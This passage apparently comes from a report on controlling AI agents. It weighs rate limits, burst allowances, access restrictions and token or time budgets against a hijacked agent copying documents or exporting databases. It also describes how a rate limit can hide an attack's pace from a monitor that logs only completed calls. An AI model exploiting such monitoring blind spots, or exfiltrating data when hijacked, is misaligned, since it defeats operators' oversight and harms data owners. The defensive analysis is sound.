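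An agent that normally makes 20 calls an hour, with a limit of 25 and a burst allowance of 40, can make at most 4,240 calls in a week, compared with its usual 3,360. Copying 10,000 documents, which took about two days in the earlier example, would take about 83 days if the agent kept up its normal work, or about 17 days if it stopped.

The same limit could be infuriating for a developer. A coding request that needs 113 tool calls, as about one in a hundred did in Zhu and colleagues' data, would normally take 34 minutes but would take nearly three hours under this limit. Raising the burst allowance to 150 would remove the delay whenever the agent had saved enough permissions, and would add only 110 calls to the weekly maximum. But a hijacked agent could then also make 150 harmful calls at once.

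Operators also need to limit how many records and how much money an agent can move, because one call can export a whole database. When a single action can cause the harm, restricting what the agent can access is more useful than restricting its speed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has urged operators to use sandboxes, human oversight and tight access controls, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

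A rate limit can also hide a change in pace from a monitor. If a hijacked agent attempts 200 calls an hour and the limit lets 25 through, a log of completed calls will show the agent working at close to its normal pace. The monitor should count attempted calls and raise an alert when an agent repeatedly hits the limit.

A token budget can contain a slowdown attack, and it also limits the cost of an agent stuck in a loop. Time budgets are less fair because they penalize an agent for a slow server. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, six agents sharing one computer each had 180 seconds. They averaged about five model turns before the time limit stopped all of them, including the legitimate agent, which had not yet exported the records it was allowed to have.
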